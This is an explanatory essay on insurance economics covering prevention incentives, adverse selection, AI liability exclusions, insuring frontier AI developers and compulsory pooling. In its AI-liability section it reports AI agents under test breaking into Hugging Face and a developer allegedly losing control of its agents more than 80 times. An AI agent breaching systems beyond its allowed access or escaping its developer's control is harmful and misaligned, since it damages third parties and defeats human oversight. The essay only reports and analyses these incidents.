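Discounts for safer houses are usually a percentage of the premium, so they are worth more when the premium is higher. Suppose stronger attachments between roof and walls cost $2,600, earn a 10% discount and last 20 years. On a $2,000 premium, the discounts are worth about $2,300 today at 6% interest, which is less than the work costs. If the premium rises to $3,000, they are worth about $3,400, which is more than it costs. But the owner now has $1,000 a year less to spend on the work.

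In *Uneven Adaptation*, Ge, Kalda and colleagues (2026) tested which effect is larger, using more than 18 million yearly policy records from Florida's Citizens. The insurer's discounts can reach 47% of the premium. Owners with damaged roofs may face higher premiums and replace their roofs anyway, so simply comparing premiums with roof replacements would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared owners in the same zip code whose policies renewed in different months of the same quarter, when Citizens was changing its rates.

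On average, higher premiums had no clear effect on whether owners strengthened their homes. When premiums rose, owners did more in areas with expensive houses and less in poorer areas. Owners of larger houses, which cost more to strengthen, responded less. A looser comparison across a whole year instead of a quarter shows a positive average effect for most of the measures. Ge and colleagues distrust this result because new fears about hurricanes late in the year could raise both premiums and roof repairs. House prices are only a rough guide to what each household can afford.

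If the finding holds, accurate pricing leads to the most prevention where people can already afford it. Grants directly address the lack of cash. California has approved grants for fire-safe roofs, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara Announces New Wildfire Safety and Insurance Protections for Californians* (2025).

Capped prices in a public insurance scheme can also weaken an owner's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a house costs $5,000 a year to insure but the scheme may charge only $3,000, and a new roof costing $1,500 a year would cut claims by 40%. At the full price, the owner would save $2,000 in premium and replace the roof. At the capped price, a 40% discount is worth only $1,200, so the owner leaves the roof alone. The scheme would still gain from the new roof, because it would save $2,000 in claims and give up only $1,200 in premium. It could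 pay the missing $300 and still come out ahead, but its managers may not do so if they can pass losses on to other insurers' customers. Schemes do offer some reward for reducing risk. The California FAIR Plan's *Discounts for Dwelling Fire Commercial Policies* (2025), for example, lists discounts of up to 16.4% off the wildfire part of the premium.

### Refusing a risk, or keeping it too briefly

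A private insurer with a good forecast can refuse to cover a house that it could have made safer. For example, a house might have an expected loss of $1,300 a year where a regulator caps the premium at $1,000. Work costing $200 a year would cut the expected loss to $900. An insurer that had to cover the house would pay for the work, because spending $200 would save $400. It would still lose $100 a year, so an insurer that can refuse the house does so, and the work is never done. Without a forecast, an insurer could not have identified this house, either to refuse it or to make it safer.

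If that reasoning is right, insurers that cover more high-risk houses should do more to make them safer. Ludington and colleagues found some support for this. Among insurers that discount only the wildfire part of the premium, those with a larger share of their customers in high-risk areas offer larger percentage discounts. Insurers that discount the whole premium show no such pattern, and the comparison involves only a couple of dozen companies. Companies may also offer the larger discounts to attract the safer houses within high-risk areas, which would be cream-skimming more than prevention.

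Prevention also takes time to pay off, and an insurer loses the later savings if the customer leaves. A leak sensor that costs an insurer $400 and saves $100 a year in claims for ten years saves $1,000 if the customer stays. At the 8% yearly cancellation rate of Californian home insurance, the expected saving falls to about $710, which still covers the cost. The car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied lost between 5% and 20% of its customers every six months. At the top of that range, the expected saving is only about $275, and an insurer would not buy the sensor. Customer loyalty, which protects less informed insurers from cream-skimming, therefore also makes prevention worthwhile.

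If other insurers can verify that a house has the sensor and charge less to insure it, the owner keeps the benefit after switching companies and so has good reason to buy the sensor. This does not help with prevention that only the current insurer can see.

Health plans face a version of this problem even with members who never leave. One cause is risk adjustment, which uses a formula such as Medicare's risk score to pay plans more for costlier members. Suppose a plan spends $500 on a programme that spares a member an illness costing $3,000 next year. If the formula would have paid the plan $3,000 extra for the illness, the plan saves $3,000 in care but loses $3,000 in payments, so it is $500 worse off. With a cruder formula that paid only $1,500 extra, it would be $1,000 better off. In *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, Chan (2026) argues along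 these lines that recalculating payments every year can act as a tax on prevention, and that a formula that predicts spending more accurately can leave people worse off. Chan proposes basing payments on a plan's expected profits and losses over the whole time a member stays.

### Prevention that attracts the people who need it

Another obstacle is that good prevention is a reason to choose a plan. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) studies insurance contracts that can change residual risk, meaning the danger that remains. The best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it, so competing plans may have to weaken prevention, give up separating high-risk from low-risk customers, or subsidise the high-risk ones.

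In an invented example, a health insurer has 80 members at low risk of diabetes in a cheap plan with limited cover, and 20 at high risk in an expensive plan with full cover and a diet coach. The high-risk members could switch, but each is $300 a year better off in the full plan. Adding the coach to the cheap plan would cost $50 per member. It would cut each low-risk member's medical bills by $80 and bring health benefits worth another $60, a net gain of $90 for each of them.

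The high-risk members value the coach at $800. Once the cheap plan has one, switching to it makes each of them $500 better off, and they would cost it far more than they paid. The insurer has three ways out:

- It can leave the coach out of the cheap plan, or cut back the service until it no longer draws the high-risk members in.
- It can put everyone in one plan at one price, but a rival could then attract the low-risk members with a cheaper offer.
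- It can make the full plan $500 cheaper to keep the high-risk members there, which costs $10,000, or $125 for each low-risk member.

Since $125 is more than the $90 each low-risk member gains, the insurer leaves the coach out, even though coaching is worth more than it costs. The harm is small if low-risk members can hire a coach themselves for $50. Chan points out that when people cannot replace the missing service privately, society is left with more avoidable losses.

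According to Chan, selection penalises prevention only when high-risk people value it more than others do, not merely because it lowers insurers' claims. Software that stops pharmacies from dispensing dangerous combinations of drugs might save an insurer the most on high-risk members, but it won't attract more of them if nobody chooses a plan because of it. Chan adds that broader cover can encourage this kind of prevention, because the insurer keeps more of the savings. If the software costs $50 per member and prevents $80 of medical bills, an insurer that pays 60% of bills saves $48 and would not buy it, while one that pays 90% saves $72 and would.

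Driving monitors fall on the favourable side of Chan's condition. Jin and Vasserman estimate that riskier drivers dislike monitoring more than safe drivers do, so a programme that improved people's driving also attracted safer customers. I expect the condition to cause the most trouble in health care, because a plan known for its diabetes clinic will attract people with diabetes. Better prediction should ease the problem where the law lets insurers use it to set prices, because a plan that can charge high-risk members more no longer has to deter them with worse service.

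### When less prevention is the better result

Better prediction can also make some precautions unnecessary. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that many precautions are fixed rules, such as always building in brick, that people follow because they cannot tell when danger is coming. With good enough predictions, they can act only when they need to.

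Suppose a warehouse pays $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, for a guard who prevents all fires. A forecast identifies 60 days that carry 95% of the year's fire risk. Guarding only those days costs $6,000 and saves $30,500. If fires would cost an average of $200,000 a year without a guard, expected losses on the unguarded days are $10,000, so the change is worthwhile. If fires would cost $1 million a year, those losses are $50,000, and the warehouse should keep its guard all year. Agrawal and colleagues likewise find that fixed rules remain attractive when a mistake would have severe consequences.

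A fall in spending on prevention is not always a bad sign. If an accurate fire map led owners in safe places to skip fire-resistant walls, it would save money without adding much danger. It would be much worse if spending fell because insurers had refused to cover dangerous houses. Telling the two cases apart would require looking at losses, not just total spending.

### What has to be true for both to rise together

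The evidence suggests that prediction leads to more prevention when it measures conduct than when it measures circumstances. Drivers took more care only while a device was recording them. A price based on age, address or past illness can be just as accurate without giving the customer a way to lower it. The reward also has to cover the cost of prevention, and the customer has to have the money to pay for it. The reward was apparently large enough for monitored drivers, but it is not for most Californian houses, where a building code has achieved what discounts of one or two hundred dollars are unlikely to.

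Better prediction does not necessarily lead to more prevention when the party that could reduce a risk can get rid of it for less than it would cost to reduce it, or when someone else collects the savings or pays for the losses. This problem extends beyond households. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), AI providers would spend too little on safety if insurance covered all the harm and they bore no liability.

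Insurers' use of aerial photographs will probably soon test whether better prediction leads to more prevention, because the photographs show things an owner can change, such as brush and an old roof. An insurer can use the same picture to offer a discount for a new roof or to cancel the policy. California already requires insurers that price wildfire risk to tell customers their risk score and how much each improvement would save them, and to let them appeal. If insurers that refuse coverage also had to tell owners what work would change the decision, owners would have a reason to do that work before they ended up in the residual market.

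## Who carries the risk of harm from AI systems

In the markets described so far, insurers used AI to predict other people's losses. Companies that build or use AI can also cause losses and want insurance against them. Insurers know little about how large these losses will be, and since late 2025 many have started to exclude AI-related losses from their ordinary policies.

### How AI dropped out of ordinary liability policies

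An American company that injures someone or damages their property usually relies on commercial general liability insurance to pay the damages and legal costs. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they covered harm from it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this worries insurers because one error can lead to thousands of identical claims, as when a misconfigured vision system passes an entire faulty production run before anyone notices.

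The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which includes nearly every chatbot and coding tool. An insurer could therefore deny a later claim against a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

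Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley had all filed the standard forms or their own versions by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

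Those records count permissions to use an exclusion, rather than policies that contain one. An insurer that has filed an exclusion can still leave it off a customer's contract, and one insurer may file in dozens of states. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND, a policy institute, read insurers' filings and found that most had not declared a position on AI losses. There was not yet a leading court case on how broadly to interpret "arising out of".

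### Sorting customers without predicting anything

An insurer that excludes AI losses can leave its rivals with riskier customers even if it can't tell which customers are risky. Suppose 100 similar firms have general liability cover. Eighty use AI only to draft letters and have expected AI losses of $100 a year each. The other twenty let AI agents deal with customers and have expected AI losses of $1,600 a year each. An insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI has to add the average, $400, to every premium.

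A rival now adds the AI exclusion to its policy and charges $400 less. If the eighty light users think AI cover is worth at most $250, they all switch to the rival. The silent insurer keeps the twenty heavy users, and its AI losses rise from $400 to $1,600 per customer. This is informational adverse selection, because the firms sort themselves based on what each knows about its own AI use. It puts pressure on the silent insurer to exclude AI as well.

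That pressure depends on the rival cutting its price. If insurers add the exclusion and keep the premium the same, customers who notice have a reason to switch to insurers whose policies are silent on AI. A defence lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expects this market pressure to make some insurers hesitate to add the exclusion, and expects others to cover AI for an extra premium.

### What specialist insurers check, and what they charge

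Several start-ups now insure AI risks that ordinary policies exclude, and they differ in how closely they examine customers. Testudo, which planned to sell through the Lloyd's market in London, covers firms that use AI systems bought from vendors. Its policy pays for financial losses from AI errors, injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and leaked data. Germond (2025) reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that Testudo promised not to conduct invasive audits. Testudo also declined to insure AI developers, or vendors that modify a developer's model.

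Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the company wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. If this works, Harbor will have records of each client's agents that no other insurer can see, as Progressive had with its driving monitors. It could then keep the careful clients and leave the careless ones to insurers that do not monitor agents, such as Testudo.

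In November 2026, Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for small businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). But Rosanes found in August that contractors had no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one whose products state regulators oversee in the ordinary way.

The companies that build the most capable models have the hardest risk to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the best available figures on price, though they come from conversations with insurers and not from policies sold. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy's maximum payout, and insurance against technology companies' professional errors costs 0.3% to 3%. Trout expects insurance against catastrophic harm from frontier AI to cost 6% to 10%, so a developer that wanted $300 million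 of cover would pay $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects insurers not to offer cover much above $500 million. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with very little cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is persuasive for everyday errors but weaker for catastrophes, since most cyber policies, decades after insurers first sold them, still have low limits or exclude the worst attacks.

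### Who pays for what insurers exclude

Suppose a builder with $400,000 in assets uses a chatbot to work out how much weight a balcony can hold. The balcony collapses, and a court orders the builder to pay an injured guest $1.5 million. If the builder's insurance covers the claim, the guest receives the full amount. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the builder loses the full $400,000 and the guest is still owed $1.1 million. Public health and disability programmes may pay for some of the guest's care. The guest could also sue the company that made the chatbot, but would probably have to show that the company was at fault.

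The cost of harm from an AI system falls first on the firm that used it, then on the victim, and finally on the state. Large developers can pay much bigger claims themselves. Trout estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Smaller developers could not survive a judgment that large. Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so victims and governments carry most of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

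Who carries the risk of harm from AI systems has so far depended little on insurance, as the largest incident of 2026 shows. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI failed to stop the attack and deceived the public about it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to order changes at the company (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

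Liability insurance pays damages owed to other people but does not usually pay for a company to change how it works, so OpenAI would bear that cost even with generous cover. A hacked company pays for its own repairs, or its cyber insurer does, until one of them recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI is right, the labs would be harder to insure, because insurers rely on their customers not all having the same accident.

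### Could insurers make developers safer?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can act as private regulators by setting prices according to risk, inspecting customers, and refusing those who take too little care. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases where this failed. Trout discusses both sides and notes that insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, since someone else pays for the accident.

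A hypothetical developer has $500 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $6 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $10 million of harm a year.

| | What the measure saves the developer per year | Does it pay $6 million for the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2.5 million | No |
| $2 billion of cover, and the insurer cannot tell who has taken the measure | $0 | No |
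| $2 billion of cover, and the insurer checks and cuts the premium | $10 million | Yes |

Without insurance, the developer ignores any harm beyond the $500 million it can lose. An insurer that checks the developer's precautions makes it account for all of the harm, which is the effect Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. But an insurer that cannot check makes things worse than no insurance, because the developer would then skip a $2 million safety measure that it would have paid for uninsured.

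Abraham and Schwarcz give reasons to expect that insurers won't check. Some underprice to win customers, and some help customers avoid liability with box-ticking exercises. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may also lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also argue that cyber insurers have struggled to tell one company's technical risk from another's, and they expect AI insurers to fall back on simple facts such as a company's size and sector. Premiums would then discourage a developer from expanding without rewarding it for operating more safely.

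A developer that can pay $2 billion gains the full $10 million from the measure without any insurance. Insurance can improve its behaviour only if the developer underestimates the danger or cuts corners to stay ahead of rivals. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it values the measure at $1 million and does not take it. A premium based on the true 1% would change its decision. Trout's case for insuring the largest developers rests on errors and pressures like these, so it depends on insurers judging the danger better than the companies that build the models.

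Insurers have at least once priced a danger reasonably well with few losses to go on. A 1981 study calculated that American nuclear premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned study had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events came closer to the insurers' figure. But before September 11, 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, much as they later did with AI, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with few past losses, but fail badly when they have not thought of it.

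By that standard, AI catastrophes are now a recognised danger. But nuclear insurers had engineers inspecting a few kinds of plant that changed slowly, whereas AI models change every few months. An insurer may therefore do better by requiring particular precautions than by trying to price the risk precisely. Cyber insurers already refuse customers who do not use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login.

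### Whether audits could fill the gap

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

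An insurer could use audits to compare how well developers follow their own safety rules. Estimating the chance of a disaster also requires records of near misses. Suppose a developer loses control of its agents 80 times a year, one in 80 of those incidents reaches another company's computers, and one in 100 of those break-ins does $2 billion of harm. The chance of such a disaster is then about 1% a year, and the expected loss is $20 million. Auditors could check the first two numbers against the developer's records, but the third would still be a guess, and doubling it would double the premium.

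OpenAI seems to have incident records. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give full details and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this in court. An insurer could make the records a condition of cover, but a developer that does not need cover can decline. The Illinois audits will help insurers only if the auditors list incidents as well as procedures and insurers can read the full reports.

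### The nuclear and terrorism pools

When the United States first offered licences for commercial reactors, electricity companies held back because they could not find affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability, and provided federal cover beyond what private insurers offered. From 1959 to 1982 the limit was $560 million, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). Today the operator's own insurance pays roughly the first $500 million of damage. The owners of all the country's reactors then share the rest, up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any damage above that total.

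If 95 reactors take part and an accident costs $10 billion, insurance pays $500 million and each reactor's owner pays $100 million. The careless owner pays victims no more than each careful owner does, but the other 94 would pay $9.4 billion between them, so owners have a strong reason to watch one another. The careless owner also loses its reactor, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the bill. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor ones, and Trout reports that its ratings agree with the regulator's reports.

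After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share their losses. An insurer bears losses up to a fifth of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. With $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses, the insurer would pay $300 million and the government $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders generally.

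The surcharge does not reward precautions, because it is the same for careful and careless building owners. That matters little for office towers, whose owners can hardly prevent an attack. An AI developer has much more control over whether its model causes harm, so free federal cover would remove an important incentive to prevent it. The nuclear scheme would suit AI developers better, because the companies that cause the danger pay most of the bill up to the cap.

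European countries rely more on taxpayers to cover nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the minimum layers of compensation under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states jointly. Governments thus provide more than half of the €1.5 billion.

### Copying the pools for AI

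Trout proposes requiring each of the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including those insurers now exclude. He would not let them use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the premium would stay within the group. Since insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, he suggests encouraging the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the state would force insurance companies to form a pool. He argues that a looser rule, requiring about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, would mostly reshuffle existing policies, with insurers competing on price and waiting to see what happened.

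*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for some harms. Strict liability matters because, where courts ask only whether a company met the industry's usual standards, an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money if those standards stay low. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that insurers and victims could disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

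An AI mutual would also be much smaller than the nuclear one. If five developers each paid an annual premium of 8% on $2 billion of coverage, the mutual would collect $800 million a year, and one full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. If two developers suffered the same kind of failure in one year, their full claims would use up five years of premiums. The members would have to promise to contribute extra money to cover such losses, as reactor owners do.

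Reactor owners could make that promise fairly easily, because most were electricity companies with their own territories and little reason to hide safety problems from one another. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and in a mutual each would have to let an insurer partly owned by its rivals examine its failures, including the kind that OpenAI allegedly would not describe to California. The mutual could hire its own inspectors and keep their findings from members, so that each developer would see its own premium but not the reasons for anyone else's.

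## When compulsory pooling is justified

An insurer owned by AI developers would have to decide whether its careful members should pay as much as its careless ones. Lawmakers face the same choice when they consider requiring people with different expected losses to share costs. Charging customers according to their risk can reward care and bring low-risk people into the market, but it also leaves high-risk people with bills that they, or the public, may be unable to pay.

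### Five instruments

Pooling can mean several rules, which affect the 100 drivers in the earlier example differently. Eighty of them have an expected loss of $500 a year each and the other twenty $1,500, so the average is $700.

| Instrument | What it does to the 100 drivers | What can go wrong if the law does nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a rating factor | Insurers may not use, say, a test that separates the two groups | Insurers use other facts that reveal much the same thing |
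| One price for all | Each insurer charges all its customers the same | Low-risk drivers leave, and insurers try to put off high-risk ones |
| Compulsory purchase | All 100 buy cover | High-risk drivers still pay $1,500 |
| Risk adjustment | Insurers pay $200 into a fund for each low-risk customer and receive $800 for each high-risk one | Insurers select people whose risk the formula misjudges |
| Public insurer | The state covers everyone for $700, or only those whom insurers refuse | If it covers only the refused, it loses $800 on each |

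Compulsory purchase and a common price can pool high and low risks and hold the pool together if they are combined with risk adjustment, but neither is enough alone. For example, if every driver pays $700, a risk-adjustment fund can take $200 from the insurer for each low-risk driver and pay it $800 for each high-risk one. The insurer then has $500 to cover a low-risk driver and $1,500 to cover a high-risk one, so it has no reason to prefer either.

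Banning a single factor is the weakest of the five. Suppose the law forbids the test, but 60 of the low-risk drivers and ten of the high-risk ones live in the east of a city, and the rest live in the west. Insurers that price by address will charge $643 in the east and $833 in the west. A low-risk driver in the west then pays more than under a common price or full classification. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014) warn that car insurers forbidden to use age might turn to zip codes. They add that banning a crude factor might instead push insurers to measure something closer to the cause of accidents, such as driving experience.

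### The case for letting insurers sort

Dionne and Rothschild point out that banning risk-based pricing can hurt low-risk people without helping anyone. In the earlier case where the eighty low-risk drivers would pay at most $650 for cover, a common price leaves all eighty without cover, and the other twenty pay $1,500, as they would have without the ban.

The economists Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow argued in 1986 that even when a ban on classification helps high-risk people, a government could do better by allowing classification and taxing the people who gain from it. In their model, insurers offer different amounts of cover, but a simpler version with full cover shows the idea.

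Suppose 40 of the low-risk drivers value cover at $680 and everyone else values it at well over $1,000. Under a common price, those 40 leave and the price settles at $833. Suppose the government then allows prices by class, adds a tax of $167 to each low-risk policy and gives each high-risk driver $667 towards their premium. The high-risk drivers still pay $833. The low-risk drivers pay $667, so the 40 who had left come back, and the other 40 save $167 each. All 80 low-risk drivers are better off than under the ban, and nobody is worse off.

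Classification increases the total gain available to drivers because it lowers the price for people who would otherwise leave the market. Without the tax and the grant, though, each high-risk driver pays $667 more than under the ban. The low-risk drivers gain about $20,500 in total, more than enough to cover the high-risk drivers' combined loss of $13,300, but an insurance market has no mechanism for transferring the money.

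Classification also costs money. In the earlier example of a $100 test for each applicant, high-risk drivers lost more than low-risk drivers gained, so the winners could not have compensated the losers. Crocker and Snow accepted that this could happen at some levels of cost, which seemed to mean that a ban could sometimes be justified. But Casey Rothschild argued in *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) that bans are inefficient even when classification is costly, because the government can provide part of the cover itself.

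Suppose a public scheme covers half of every driver's losses for $350 a year, and private insurers sell the other half. Without a test, the private half also costs $350. With the test, low-risk drivers would pay $375 for it, $250 for claims and $125 for testing, so no insurer tests. The scheme has ended the wasteful spending without banning the test. If the test cost only $50, insurers would use it, and high-risk drivers would pay $1,100 in total, which is less than the $1,500 they would pay without the public half.

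But governments rarely pay the compensation that the argument for allowing classification relies on. Avraham and colleagues note that social insurance is often politically out of reach. Dionne and Rothschild add that a government may not know enough to design the right scheme, particularly when classification technology is changing fast, and they urge extreme caution in applying the argument to genetic tests. For someone who cares about the worse off, a ban can then be better than classification without compensation, even though classification with compensation would be better than both. In *The Theory of Risk Classification*, Crocker, Rothschild and Snow (2025) treat the efficiency of classification as depending on who knows what, and on whether applicants learn about their own risk from being classified.

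The efficiency gain from pricing by risk can also be very small. Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild estimated that letting British insurers price annuities by sex would gain at most 0.018% to 0.025% of retirement wealth, or £18 to £25 for someone with £100,000. A government might reasonably give that up to avoid charging women more.

Some defenders of classification appeal to equality instead of efficiency. Suppose low-risk drivers value cover at $750 and high-risk drivers value it at $1,800. At a common price of $700, each low-risk driver gains $50 and each high-risk driver gains $1,100. Class prices of $500 and $1,500 make the gains much more equal, at $250 and $300. The argument is sound if insurance is the only thing being distributed. It is less convincing when high-risk people are already worse off because of the illness or danger that makes them expensive to insure.

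### Insurance against becoming a bad risk

Ordinary yearly insurance covers the medical bills of someone who falls ill, but not the higher premiums that follow. People would like to insure against the risk of those higher premiums too, which is called reclassification risk.

A private contract can protect people against becoming more expensive to insure if they pay more up front. Suppose 100 people each have an expected cost of $500 this year. Next year the expected cost will rise to $1,500 for 20 of them and stay at $500 for the rest, but nobody knows yet who the 20 will be. An insurer that charges everyone $500 now and $700 next year will lose the 80 who stay healthy, because a rival will insure them for $500. It can keep them by charging $700 now and $500 next year. Total premiums still equal total costs over the two years, and nobody gains by leaving.

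Over a working life, however, the early payments would be large, and the people making them would be young and often short of money. Compulsory pooling prevents people from leaving after good news, so it achieves the same result without those payments.

Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated what this protection is worth. They used three years of health claims and plan choices from one large American employer to simulate a market in which everyone must buy one of two insurance plans, one covering about 90% of medical costs and the other about 60%.

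When insurers could not use health in pricing, healthier people chose the cheaper plan, which raised the price of the better plan until everybody had the cheaper one, covering 60% of costs. A typical person would have paid $619 a year to have the 90% plan instead, priced at its average cost for the whole population. When insurers could sort people into four health groups, more people bought the better plan, but premiums jumped when health changed. A 25-year-old with typical risk aversion would have paid $3,082 a year until 65 to return to the market without health pricing. The harm from reclassification was about five times the harm from adverse selection.

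That ratio depends on everyone having to buy insurance. If healthy people could go without it, adverse selection might cause much larger losses than it does when they can only switch to a thinner plan. The result also assumes a steady income. People usually earn less when they are young and healthy, so pricing by health gives them lower premiums when money is tight, which reduces the loss. That benefit disappears if insurers may also price by age, since the young then get low premiums anyway.

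Real insurers may also pass on less of an increase in expected costs than the simulation assumes. Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2018), in *Reclassification Risk in the Small Group Health Insurance Market*, studied a large American insurer that covered more than 300,000 people at over 12,000 small employers between 2012 and 2015, before most federal limits on pricing applied to these employers. The insurer passed on only 5% to 43% of increases in a firm's expected costs. If one of a firm's five employees developed diabetes, adding $25,000 a year to expected costs, passing on the full amount would raise premiums by $5,000 per employee. At this insurer's rates, the increase would be $250 to $2,150.

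A rule of one price for all would therefore have added little. Even the highest estimate puts its annual value to an employee at $157 in the year after joining and $969 in the tenth year. Fleitas and colleagues found no sign that the insurer was raising prices gradually, and neither market power nor the difficulty of shopping around explained its restraint. They suggest that it was keeping an unwritten long-term agreement with its customers.

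The two studies are compatible, since one simulates what competition could do and the other measures what one company did. An unwritten bargain of this kind works only while employers with healthy staff stay with their insurer, so a better-informed rival could end it by offering those employers lower premiums. Better prediction could therefore create a need for compulsory pooling in markets that have so far done without it.

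### What is left when prediction is perfect

Suppose one of a hundred houses burns down each year, at a cost of $500,000. If nobody knows which one it will be, each owner pays a $5,000 premium. If a forecast narrows the danger to ten houses, their owners pay $50,000 each and the other ninety pay nothing. If it identifies the house, that owner's premium equals the full $500,000 loss, so insurance no longer spreads the loss among owners. The insurer's total claims are the same in all three cases.

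In *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026), Justin Sydnor, who holds a chair in risk management and insurance at the University of Wisconsin, considers forecasts that could identify, three to six months ahead, which houses a fire or hailstorm will hit. An insurer could then profit only by selling to people who lacked the forecast. Sydnor would rather firms invested in preventing losses. A few months' warning would let an owner clear brush or move valuables.

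Insurance is far from this limit, and for short-range forecasts a milder remedy than a common price might be enough. If a policy fixed its price for five years and the insurer could not cancel it, owners would buy cover before anyone could predict which houses would be damaged. Owners could still leave after a reassuring forecast, so the policy would need an early charge like the one in the health example. Compulsory pooling is more useful against slower changes in knowledge, such as a genetic test, which can identify a person as high-risk for life.

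### When fewer customers mean more losses covered

A common price usually drives some low-risk people out of the market, which critics treat as a failure. The actuary Guy Thomas proposed in 2008 that the public should care instead about loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for.

Suppose 1,000 people might buy $100,000 of life insurance. Two hundred have a 4% chance of dying in the period and 800 have a 1% chance, so the expected number of deaths is 16, eight in each group. Insurers have no expenses and break even.

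| | Low-risk people insured | High-risk people insured | Price | Share of losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices by class | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | $1,000 or $4,000 | 50% |
| One price, moderate exit | 300 | 150 | $2,000 | 56% |
| One price, strong exit | 200 | 125 | $2,154 | 44% |

If a moderate number of low-risk people leave the pool, 50 fewer people have insurance than under class prices, but insurance pays for nine deaths instead of eight because each high-risk policy is four times as likely to pay out as a low-risk one. If many more leave, insurance pays for only seven deaths.

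Insurers break even, so claims equal premiums, and a common price covers more losses exactly when total spending on insurance rises. With moderate exit, total spending rises from $800,000 to $900,000. Low-risk people's spending rises from $400,000 to $600,000, because those who stay pay double, while high-risk people's spending falls from $400,000 to $300,000. With strong exit, total spending falls to about $700,000, because low-risk spending rises only to about $431,000 and high-risk spending falls to about $269,000.

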